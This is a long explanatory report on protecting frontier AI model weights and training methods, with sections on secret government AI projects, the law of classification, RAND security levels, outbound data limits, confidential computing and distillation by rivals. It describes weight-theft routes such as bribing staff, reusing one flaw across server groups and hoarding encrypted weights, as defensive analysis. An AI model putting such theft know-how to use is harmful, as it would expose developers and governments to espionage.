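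Companies can reduce the risk that queries reveal training data by removing duplicates from the data, or by using differential privacy, which limits how much any one document can affect the weights. Carlini and colleagues warned in 2020 that deduplication cannot prevent every attack, and that differential privacy slows training and often makes the model less accurate. It is safer to keep classified data out of any model the public can query. The Pentagon's plan to train separate military copies does this, but Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* warns that a shared copy could still reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance.

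### Methods leak through people

These attacks reveal little about how a company trained its model. A rival can learn more about that from the company's employees and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways training methods can leak. The experts they consulted thought the ones involving people were highly feasible even for the least capable adversaries. Stealing a model's weights also reveals some of the techniques used to produce them.

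Outsiders rebuilt GPT-2 within months from OpenAI's technical paper, even though OpenAI had withheld the code, data and full weights. Companies have since disclosed less about their models. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, data and training method.

Even if a company publishes less, its methods can still leak when researchers talk or change jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might need shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on where its researchers travel, whom they talk to, and how much of the work each one knows to protect its methods against the most capable states. They expect these measures to hurt productivity more than guarding weights does, because researchers have to discuss their methods to improve them.

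## Proposals for secret training and public release, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, several writers proposed that people who build the most advanced AI work under rules like those for nuclear weapons designers, such as shielded rooms, government vetting and travel limits. Most of these writers also wanted the public to have AI eventually, so they had to consider what to keep secret, what to sell, and who would pay in the meantime.

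### A government project, with customers later

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In one essay, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running the most important AI research by 2027 or 2028. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to become the most powerful military weapon. He argued that a startup could not protect it from Chinese spies and that no chief executive should command it alone.

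Aschenbrenner expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, where they would work under constant monitoring and keep the weights and training methods secret. AI and cloud companies would join the government in a joint venture, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build aircraft for the Pentagon. Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The public would get civilian products once "the initial peril" had passed, and companies might publish the weights of models a couple of years old. His precedent was Boeing, which built bombers for the military before it used the same technology in the 707 airliner. But he gave no test for when the peril would be over, and the officials running the project would have good reasons to keep delaying the release.

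In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the recommendation as a sign that the government might seek more control over AI. The comparison to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, suggests federal money and wartime secrecy. It helps little in deciding what the public should get, because the original project had no paying customers.

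*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) covers the finances in more detail. Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a company that studies AI and national security, interviewed over 100 specialists and concluded that the government would struggle to pay for everything. The largest cloud companies were expecting to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Private investors would therefore keep paying to make the models more capable, and would earn the profits from any model known to be secure enough to sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI, because investors have little reason to. The Energy Department would probably supervise the project, but many of the specialists doubted that officials could run it day to day.

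Harris and Harris call the route from the secret site to the market an "offramp." It depends on knowing which models are safe to sell, and they leave that question to the project's designers. They accept that the project itself could not be kept secret, because its data center would use too much electricity to hide. Their evidence is hard to check, since many of the people they interviewed are anonymous and they blacked out parts of the published version.

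### Fewer people, or fewer models

A secret project might not need all of its staff to work in secure facilities. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) examines how the US government could protect an AI Manhattan Project from the most capable foreign spies, a level of protection RAND calls Security Level 5. It describes sealed buildings with armed guards and no outside network connection. Staffing them would be difficult. By one estimate, nearly half of the top AI researchers come from China, and many might never pass a background check. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told Tschirhart and Stockton that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would work at a startup instead.

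Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, told Tschirhart and Stockton that the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who work directly with the weights. This makes secret training look more practical than the comparison with Los Alamos, the bomb project's closed town, would suggest. Selling the model would still be a problem. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure nobody could extract its weights. The article does not cover who would pay for the project or what the public would get.

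In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposed restricting fewer models. Arnold, a political scientist, has written about the harms of too much government secrecy, but he thinks AI companies are too easy to spy on. He would leave low-risk models almost unregulated. Companies with intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety information, while the state enforced secrecy for the weights and new training methods. High-risk models and the methods for building them would be state secrets, with security-cleared staff and government-audited data centers. The government would share the cost of security. The public would keep access to low-risk models and presumably to intermediate-risk ones.

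The threshold for secrecy is hard to set. Arnold would judge a model by abilities such as making decisions on its own, planning strategically, and keeping its goals when someone tries to change them. Commercial models improve at these with every version, so a company's best-selling product could become classified at its next upgrade. Officials would then have to raise the threshold or take the product off the market, even if foreign companies sold something similar. The satellite regulators faced the same choice and eventually tied their limits to what foreigners were selling.

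### Four ways to combine secrecy with sales

The proposals draw on four basic designs, which differ mainly in what reaches customers and when.

Under full secrecy, customers get no access to the model, so it can stay on machines with no connection to the internet. That makes this design the easiest to enforce, but also the hardest to fund. It might suit a specialized model for codebreaking or weapons design, which few people would have bought anyway. For a general model, taxpayers would have to replace the revenue from hundreds of millions of users.

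Under lagged release, the government uses the model in secret for some months before the company sells it. By the time customers can buy the model, it is older and may have strong competitors. On the day of release, the weights have to move to machines that serve the public. Release is also hard to reverse. Under the White House order on classification, officials can reclassify information they have declassified and released only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. Even if the company shut down its API, rivals would keep what they had already learned from the model's answers.

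A third possibility is to sell a smaller official version, distilled from the secret model. The secret model would generate answers to many ordinary questions at the closed site. Officials would remove answers on dangerous subjects and carry out the rest, and the company would train the smaller model on the remaining answers for public sale. The original weights would stay offline. Rivals could still copy the smaller model, but they would struggle to extract abilities it never learned.

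A hundred people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would take about two months to screen a million answers of 500 words each. A project would probably use software for most of the screening and accept some mistakes. Derivative classification also poses a legal problem, because it includes "generating in new form" information that is already classified. Officials would have to decide that the answers revealed nothing secret before anyone could sell a model trained on them.

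Finally, a company could sell its best model immediately and keep only the training methods secret. This is close to what the leading American companies already do, and it brings in the most money. It leaves the weights on public-facing machines and lets rivals start copying the model at once, but a rival that copies one model may still not know how to build the next. China seems to have tried a version of this. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but Harris and Harris cite a report that the company made some employees hand in their passports because they knew things that might be state secrets.

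### How much lead a delay buys

A simple calculation, which comes from none of these proposals and uses invented numbers, shows when a delay stops being useful. Suppose a secret model has some new ability, and rivals would reach the same ability without help after a months. The company releases the model to the public in month p, and rivals then need d months to copy the ability from it. The lead lasts until rivals succeed by one route or the other, so its length in months is

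min(a, p + d)

If rivals need seven months on their own (a = 7) and two months to copy a public model (d = 2), the results are:

| Month of public release (p) | Month when rivals could finish copying (p + d) | Length of the lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 8 | 10 | 7 |
| 12 | 14 | 7 |

Each month of delay up to month five adds a month to the company's lead. Further delay loses the company sales without extending its lead, because rivals match the model on their own in month seven. The longest useful delay is therefore a − d. If copying is no faster than independent work, releasing the model immediately doesn't reduce the company's lead.

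In practice nobody knows a in advance, which makes a longer delay more attractive. Suppose rivals are equally likely to need four or ten months, which still averages seven. Releasing in month five gives a lead of four or seven months, an average of 5.5. Waiting until month eight gives a lead of four or ten months, an average of seven. The extra three months add a month and a half of lead on average, although half the time they add nothing.

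The risk of theft makes delaying release less attractive. If spies steal the weights in month three, the lead ends then, and holding the model back for more than one month would have been pointless. A project that expects to lose its weights quickly should therefore spend money on security before it gives up sales. Harris and Harris recommend roughly this, arguing that the United States has no real lead until it secures its laboratories.

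The formula also treats an ability as something rivals either have or lack, but a rival's copy may be less capable than the original. It also leaves out revenue. If a company needs this year's sales to pay for training next year's model, a long delay could protect its current lead but cause it to fall behind on the next model.

It also counts every month as equally valuable. *Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, points out that a fixed delay matters more as AI progress speeds up. It uses numbers from a forecasting model made by the AI Futures Project. At one stage, the newest AI makes software research 2.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, while a model three months older might make it twice as fast. At a much later stage, the speedups are 1,700 times and 84 times. The advantage from the same three months grows from 1.4-fold to about 20-fold. These figures are guesses,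 but they explain why some people would fight hard over a delay of a few months.

### How private weights could become classified

Most of these designs assume that the government can legally classify a company's model. Under the White House order, it can do so only if it owns or controls the model, or had it produced.

A contract is the simplest way to meet this condition. If an agency pays a company to train a model, the company is producing it for the government, and officials may classify it. A contractor that creates something it believes should be secret must protect it and send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Ordinary subscriptions to a model built for the public would probably not be enough, and neither would a small government shareholding, although a controlling one might be. Even with a contract, officials cannot classify basic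 research that is not clearly related to national security, so some general training methods could remain unclassified.

The government would find it harder to classify a model whose developer doesn't want a government contract. The secrecy orders of the 1970s reached private inventors, but only those who applied for patents. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied on the Defense Production Act, which helps the government obtain supplies for national defense. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that this law is a poor basis for secrecy because it is meant to increase the supply of scarce things, and anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without limit. Courts also expect Congress to give explicit permission before an agency claims authority over a question of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have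 to pass a new law.

The Atomic Energy Act is a useful precedent for a technology that is both secret and commercial. Under the Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret." The 1954 version loosened the rules so that private companies could use nuclear research to generate electricity. However, the government could separate power stations from bombs more easily than it could separate the harmless and dangerous uses of a single AI model.

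The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some models. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb could be illegally communicating restricted data, even if it had pieced the answer together from public sources. If anyone could retrieve the information from published weights, the weights might be secret from the day they contained it. If a company kept its weights private and filtered the answers, perhaps only the blocked answers would be secret. But the Act would not make a model secret for being good at breaking into computers or doing AI research.

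The courts have hardly tested the born-secret rule. In 1979 Howard Morland used public sources and interviews to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and a federal judge blocked publication because the article put certain ideas together for the first time. The secret came out anyway when a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The judge's order therefore does not bind other courts.

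A born-secret law for AI research would face the same free-speech challenge. To stop someone from publishing, the government has to show that publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. Mark and Scher doubt that fears about future AI would meet this standard without hard evidence. They think courts would probably protect training algorithms as speech, but not weights. They also expect courts to be more lenient toward a licensing system for releasing models, if it had clear standards, quick decisions and a right to appeal. The government could therefore find it easier to delay a model's release than to stop a researcher who had never signed a secrecy agreement from publishing. Companies can already enforce secrecy agreements against employees who have signed them.

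Even with a new law, writing the rules could take too long. By Mark and Scher's count, the White House budget office can spend 90 days reviewing a proposed rule and another 90 on the final one, with 30 to 60 days in between for public comment. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, as long as the lead in the example above. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this process. Exceptions already exist for military matters and emergencies.

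Officials might not need a law if they can persuade companies to cooperate, as they persuaded the satellite operators. RUSI described Washington's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 as a display of economic coercion with little mention of regulation. Such pressure is quick, but it gives companies no clear standard to follow and courts less to review.

### Objections to secret national projects

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. AI companies, unlike makers of warheads, release their products to millions of people, some of whom may misuse them. A project designed to keep out foreign spies would not by itself deal with misuse by customers. Aschenbrenner anticipated part of this objection. He noted that private companies are never allowed to possess a finished nuclear weapon, so his project would be much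 more of a private-sector effort than the nuclear program. But it would still have to decide what to release, and nuclear history offers little guidance on that.

Gibbons does find the comparison useful as a warning about giving one person too much power. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a dangerous model. Aschenbrenner considers control by company executives a reason for a government project, because he trusts courts, laws and military tradition to restrain the government. Harris and Harris are less confident that the existing checks would be enough, and suggest requiring several people to approve major decisions, protecting whistleblowers, and letting overseers talk directly to researchers. These precautions are sensible, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether they were working.

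Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the R Street Institute, opposes government control more generally, including both outright ownership and softer arrangements such as shareholdings or profit-sharing. He argues that companies discover what works by competing, and that government control would leave officials choosing the winners. He prefers to address AI's problems through broad taxes and general regulations. His argument is strong against merging the leading companies into one project, as Aschenbrenner expected, because a merged company would have no domestic rival to expose its mistakes. The best reply is that competition does not reward companies for stopping foreign spies, since a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind one that doesn't. This is a reason for the government to pay for security or require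 it, which it could do without owning the companies.

Another critique, *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable*, argues that the government can keep its secrets without classifying the models, because a general model is of limited use for secret work until someone gives it the secret context. Agencies already protect that context well, so everyone else could keep using the same base model. This seems right for tasks like analyzing intelligence reports, but it is less convincing for finding flaws in widely used software, because a capable model may need no secret information to do that.

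Other critics worry about safety researchers, auditors and others outside the companies who need the best models for their work. *Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind the best internal ones, and that government involvement will lengthen the delay. Outsiders would then be checking the most powerful systems with weaker tools. The America First Policy Institute similarly complained that voluntary government tests can miss the best models, because these are undisclosed and open only to company staff.

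One solution is to give selected outsiders early access. A comment on the essay argues that this will get easier, because companies will want systems that are secure even against their own employees, and could let outsiders use the same systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has said that OpenAI let it evaluate one model without the usual safeguards before release. This is only a partial precedent, because outsiders would need permission to use a model for months of research, not just to test it.

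If the model were classified, early access would also require a clearance, and Top Secret clearances were taking about eight months on average in 2026. If the public release came six months after the model was finished, a researcher who applied for a clearance on the day it was finished could probably buy access before the clearance came through.

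## Protecting weights on the machines that serve the public, 2024 to 2026

Even if a company trains a model in secret, releasing it means putting the weights on machines that answer requests from the internet. The weights then have to stay secret for as long as the model is on sale. Between 2024 and 2026, security researchers worked out in some detail what this would take, but the strongest protections they described are for models with no public customers.

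### RAND's five levels

In 2024, RAND published a scale of five security levels for model weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government officials. They divided attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states, and listed 38 ways to steal weights.

The experts then estimated, on a scale of 1 to 5, how likely each group was to succeed with each method against an ordinary technology company. A 1 meant a chance of 20% or less, and a 5 meant more than 80%. Bribing an employee scored 1 for amateurs, 4 for criminal syndicates and 5 for the most capable states. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for everyone except state hackers. RAND generally placed the defense against a method at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1. By that rule, defenses against bribery belong at level 3 and defenses against planted employees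 at level 4.

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly good ordinary practice, such as strong passwords and prompt software updates. The higher levels differ more sharply.

| | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it should stop | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
| Where the weights are | Machines used for nothing less secure | A physically separate setup, at least in its own room | An isolated network or sealed devices |
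| Example limit on outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for staff who run their own code on them | 5% of the weights' size a year, over all connections | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network, after review |
| Independent layers of defense | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A public service can meet RAND's level 3 if its software accepts only text and returns only the model's answer. At level 4, the company has to build the important limits into hardware, because RAND no longer trusts ordinary software to enforce them. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet level 4, although a specially arranged one might.

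Level 5 adds armed guards, a rule that nobody works on the system alone, and protection equivalent to what the government requires for its most sensitive Top Secret information. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could reach Level 5 yet, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND suggested a way to serve the public at level 5. The company would keep the weights inside sealed, tamperproof devices that could run the model but not output the weights. Similar devices already protect the secret keys used to prove websites' identities. But those keys are tiny, whereas a large model has to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND knew of no device that could protect an AI model this way.

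The experts agreed much more about how to stop criminals than about how to stop states. Some thought level 3 would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states, so levels 4 and 5 are informed guesses. Classifying something also doesn't guarantee it level 5 protection in practice, since several US intelligence agencies are on RAND's list of organizations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

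### A standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out draft requirements for level 5, concentrating on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though they did not necessarily endorse all of it.

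To keep out an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, the company would put its research on an air-gapped network, which could link several buildings through encrypted lines. Within this network, the weights of the most capable models would stay in "Weight Enclaves", each confined to one building and running only software that the company had tested and signed. No network would connect the enclaves to each other, so staff would have to carry weights between them on encrypted storage devices.

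Employees would fall into five levels of sensitivity, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each higher level. Only people at the top level could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues call this the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearances. They are unsure whether it would be enough without the government's help.

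The design does not allow for public customers. Thiergart and colleagues specify that the network contains "no publicly accessible system components". They expect the main user to be a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself, when the model may be worth more for internal use than for sale. They also want to protect the model's outputs, which a public API continuously releases, because rivals could train on them.

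A company that sells models to the public could still apply the standard to some of them, because the rules cover only models above a capability threshold that the company sets. It could keep its best model on the closed network and sell weaker or older ones from ordinary data centers, but the models it sold would not have level 5 protection.

### How much data has to leave

Even on the closed network, staff need answers from the model, so some data has to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues propose using hardware to limit how fast data can leave, so that a thief who defeated every other defense would still need a very long time to extract the weights. They note that this works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. That is a reasonable assumption for a research site, but a popular public service produces enormous amounts of text.

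Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, each token takes 4 bytes, and a group of servers holding one copy of the weights produces 10,000 tokens, or 40 kilobytes, a second. If the hardware limits the group's outgoing data to that rate, a thief who took over the whole connection would need 50 million seconds, or about 19 months, to send out the weights. Customers would notice much sooner because they would get no answers.

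If the company's whole fleet produces 100 trillion tokens a day, at 2 to 4 bytes each, its daily output is 200 to 400 terabytes, or 100 to 200 times the size of the weights.

| Where the limit applies | Text sent | Time to send 2 terabytes at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| One group of servers | 40 kilobytes a second | 19 months |
| A site with 1,000 groups | 40 megabytes a second | 14 hours |
| The whole fleet | 200–400 terabytes a day | 7–14 minutes |

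No single limit on the fleet, or even on a large data center, could be both high enough for the customers and low enough to protect the weights. The company would have to limit each small group of servers separately, and with these numbers it would need as many as 116,000 groups.

Every group has the same weights and probably runs the same software, so a thief who found a flaw in one group could use it on a thousand others and take a different piece of the weights from each. Even with separate limits, the theft would again take only 14 hours. The limits would help most against someone who could reach only a few machines, such as a dishonest technician.

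Nineteen months is also too optimistic. RAND notes that a model can still perform well with compressed weights, and that even part of a model might be dangerous, so it recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. On that assumption, one group of servers could leak the model in less than two months.

RAND's example limit for level 4 is much stricter, at 5% of the weights' size a year. For this model that is 100 gigabytes, which one group of servers would send in ordinary answers in 29 days. To stay within the limit all year, the group would have to slow to about 800 tokens a second, and the company would need almost 13 times as many groups to serve the same customers.

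The company could save some of this by sending less text. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest deleting it before the answer leaves the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the tokens, deleting it would cut the outgoing data to a tenth.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would badly disrupt legitimate work. The arithmetic supports the first view for a research site and the second for a mass-market product.

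An outbound limit does almost nothing to protect training methods, for which RAND published a separate scale of five levels in 2026.

### Running a model on a machine whose owner cannot read it

Confidential computing is an attempt to build something like General Electric's locked room into the hardware, so that a company can run its model on rented servers without letting the servers' owner read the weights.

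A chip normally needs the unencrypted weights to calculate an answer. Researchers have found ways to compute on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) judged them not yet practical for AI models. The weights therefore have to be decrypted somewhere, and the aim is to do this only where nobody can see them.

The company encrypts the weights. It can then leave the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage, since the file is useless without the key. A separate key server holds the key.

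Next, the company prepares the program that will run the model. The program contains no secrets, so the company, the cloud provider and even customers can read its source code and check that it uses the weights only to answer requests. The company then calculates a fingerprint of the finished program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.

The cloud provider loads the program into a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the hardware closes off from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Debugging tools do not work inside it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement that this program is running there. The statement includes a new public key, and only the program has the matching private key.

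The program sends the statement to the key server, which checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are correct, the key server encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends back the encrypted key. Only the program can decrypt it. The program then uses the key to decrypt the weights inside the protected memory, runs the model, and sends out only the answers. Someone who controlled the rest of the machine could copy the encrypted file or shut the service down, but should not be able to read the weights.

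A cloud provider's own key service is a convenient choice of key server, but a thief who took over the AI company's administrator account could change the service's rules and request the key. For levels 4 and 5, RAND wants the key to be created inside the protected memory and never leave it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is hard to build, partly because some protected environments have no permanent storage.

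Specialized AI chips do most of the computation when a model runs, so the protection has to cover them too. Some Nvidia chips have their own protected environments, and the weights can stay encrypted until they reach one. Engineers can also attach an ordinary AI chip to the main processor's protected environment, but the data then travels between the two unencrypted.

*private ai clouds are the future of inference* describes services of this kind that Apple, Meta and Google already offer to consumers. They process requests in data centers while keeping the data private even from the operator. This is good evidence that the approach can work for many users at once. However, these systems protect the customer's data, and the operator may still keep its model's weights in other, less protected places.

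### What confidential computing leaves open

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic were similarly positive, but their view was not entirely independent of RAND's. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, says its chief executive, Dan Lahav, was also an author of RAND's study. In their paper, the two companies are still candid about what can go wrong.

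The most important gap for rented servers is protection against physical attacks. RAND wanted the protected environment to withstand someone holding the chip, and found in 2024 that the versions for AI chips did not. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that chipmakers still did not promise to stop physical attacks. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, part of the protection also depended on the main processor. A cloud provider's staff can reach the machines, so the AI company still has to trust the provider to guard the building and vet the people in it.

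The connections between chips are another problem. A frontier model is usually too big for one chip, so chips constantly pass parts of the calculation to each other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left these connections out of their study. Thiergart and colleagues would require the chips to encrypt everything they send each other, and they warn AI companies to approach chipmakers early because such features take years to develop.

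Software mistakes could also expose the weights. A thief who got into the computers that build the protected program could add a hidden way to copy the weights. If the key server still accepted an old version of the program with a known flaw, a thief could run that version and exploit the flaw. A company therefore has to withdraw permission from each old version on time, for every model and in every cloud it uses.

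A thief could also keep a copy of the encrypted weights until someone can break the encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list advances in codebreaking among the risks, and this one looks less remote since Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026. The companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell whether any system of this kind uses one of them. The weights may at least be obsolete by the time anyone can decrypt them.

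The industry group that defines confidential computing aims only to make reading the protected memory "not an economically or logically viable attack". That may be enough to deter criminals, who want a profit, but an intelligence service with a billion dollars to spend may not care whether the attack pays for itself.

If these gaps closed, the government might let technicians without clearances work on machines that held classified weights. Allowing this would be odd while chipmakers' threat models exclude attacks a technician could attempt.

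### A data center built around secrecy

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a data center designed from the start to run models at level 5. RAND thinks such centers could be built now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it considered level 5 out of reach.

The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, so that an attacker who gets into one cannot easily move to the next. Some parts are connected by data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction, for example because one end has a transmitter and no receiver. A diode that carries questions in cannot carry weights out. Because answers must still leave the system, the diodes cannot close the exit, but they make it narrower and easier to watch.

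RAND would also use formal methods on the most important components, to prove mathematically that each design does exactly what its specification requires. Ordinary testing cannot show this because nobody can test every possible input. Such proofs are practical only for fairly simple components, so RAND wants the designers to leave out every feature they do not need.

The center is a poor place to run a consumer chatbot because it has limited outside connections, its software stays fixed, and few people can enter. A company selling to the public wants to add features every few weeks and let the model search the web or run a customer's programs. RAND recommends the centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, where users can put up with more inconvenience. A government agency could use one to run a secret model for its own staff, while the company sold a different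 model elsewhere.

### Where public models run

Public models run in many places and on many kinds of chip. AI companies sell access through their own APIs and through cloud platforms such as Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. The AI companies rarely disclose which buildings hold the weights.

An essay by elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* describes models running on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, each with a different security design. In October 2025, OpenAI announced deals to add chips from Broadcom and AMD to its Nvidia ones. Using several suppliers helps a company short of chips, but its weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data center that holds them. Its engineers must also build and check a protected environment for each design.

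The US government wants more of this hardware abroad. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exporting the "full AI technology stack", from chips to finished models, to countries willing to join an American alliance. According to the essay, this will probably put American AI chips in partner countries' data centers.

That policy conflicts with classifying the models. A data center abroad depends on local guards, technicians and power companies, and on a foreign government that could demand entry. Classified weights would probably have to stay in the United States or in a few places under direct American control. Foreign customers could still use them over the internet, and the extra distance would usually add only a fraction of a second to an answer that takes several seconds. But the company would need enough chips and electricity at home to serve the whole world, and customers who want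 their data kept in their own country might buy from another company.

Even basic official guidance on securing AI data centers is new. In July 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, published a first draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. The draft examines the threats to these data centers and the gaps in their security, and makes basic recommendations.

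### How secure the leading companies are now

The Financial Times reported on December 4, 2026 that security reviews put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security. She said they were "not even fully" at level 3, well short of what it takes to stop a state like China.

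Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. The objection to the exact rating is fair, since an outsider cannot see every defense. But in its own risk report, published in August, Anthropic came to a similar conclusion about states. It described sophisticated insiders, and state hackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current protections, and added that no frontier developer could stop them yet.

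A government that classified one of these companies' models as Top Secret today would therefore have to take the model off the market or risk foreign spies stealing the weights, because the model's protection is about two levels too low. The model could return to sale once the company had built something close to level 5, which the SL5 Task Force does not expect before 2028. Today's models will probably be obsolete by then, so the added security would mainly protect their successors.

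The companies are trying to improve their security. OpenAI has reportedly recruited from the CIA, and Anthropic has also hired from American intelligence, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Rosen told the Financial Times that the next steps would be to isolate systems from outside networks, check suppliers more carefully and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. All of these could slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more."

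Protecting the weights also does not control who uses the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group reached Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected users. The group got in on the day the limited release began, through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, and Anthropic could cut the group off. But sealed chips and outbound limits would not have kept the group out, because its requests would have looked like those of ordinary users.

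## Rivals copy abilities from public answers, 2023 to 2026

A rival company can also pose as an ordinary user and train its own model on the answers it gets (distillation). OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a huge scale.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A developer collects prompts, such as math problems or programming tasks, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher. It records the answers, with any reasoning the teacher shows, and throws out the bad answers. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the recorded text one token at a time. This works like ordinary training on web pages, except that the text is full of examples of the skill the developer wants.

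The student learns more from each example if the developer can see the teacher's probabilities as well as its words. Suppose the text so far is "The dog chased the", and the teacher gives "cat" a 60% chance of coming next, "ball" 30% and "car" 10%. With those figures, the developer can train the student on all three words at once by minimizing

−Σ p(x) · log q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. If the developer sees only the text, and the teacher happened to write "cat", training just minimizes −log q(cat). The student learns nothing about how "ball" compares with "car". The developer would need about 230 answers to the same prompt to estimate the 30% figure to within roughly three percentage points.

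Commercial APIs reveal few or no probabilities, so rivals mostly learn from the text of the answers. This takes more queries but still works. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

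### From copying style to copying reasoning

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, the first well-known copy of a chatbot. They made it by training a small Meta model on 52,000 instructions and answers from an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600, and Alpaca seemed to follow instructions about as well as the OpenAI model.

Two months later, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this impression was misleading. They trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. The copies learned ChatGPT's style, and human raters thought they were about as good as ChatGPT. But on tests of knowledge and problem-solving, they closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

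Distillation became more powerful when models began to write out long reasoning before answering. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model it had trained mainly by reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt many problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek then collected about 800,000 examples, some 600,000 of which contained reasoning, and used them to train six smaller open models. One, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the experiment showed others how much a smaller model could gain from training on a stronger model's reasoning.

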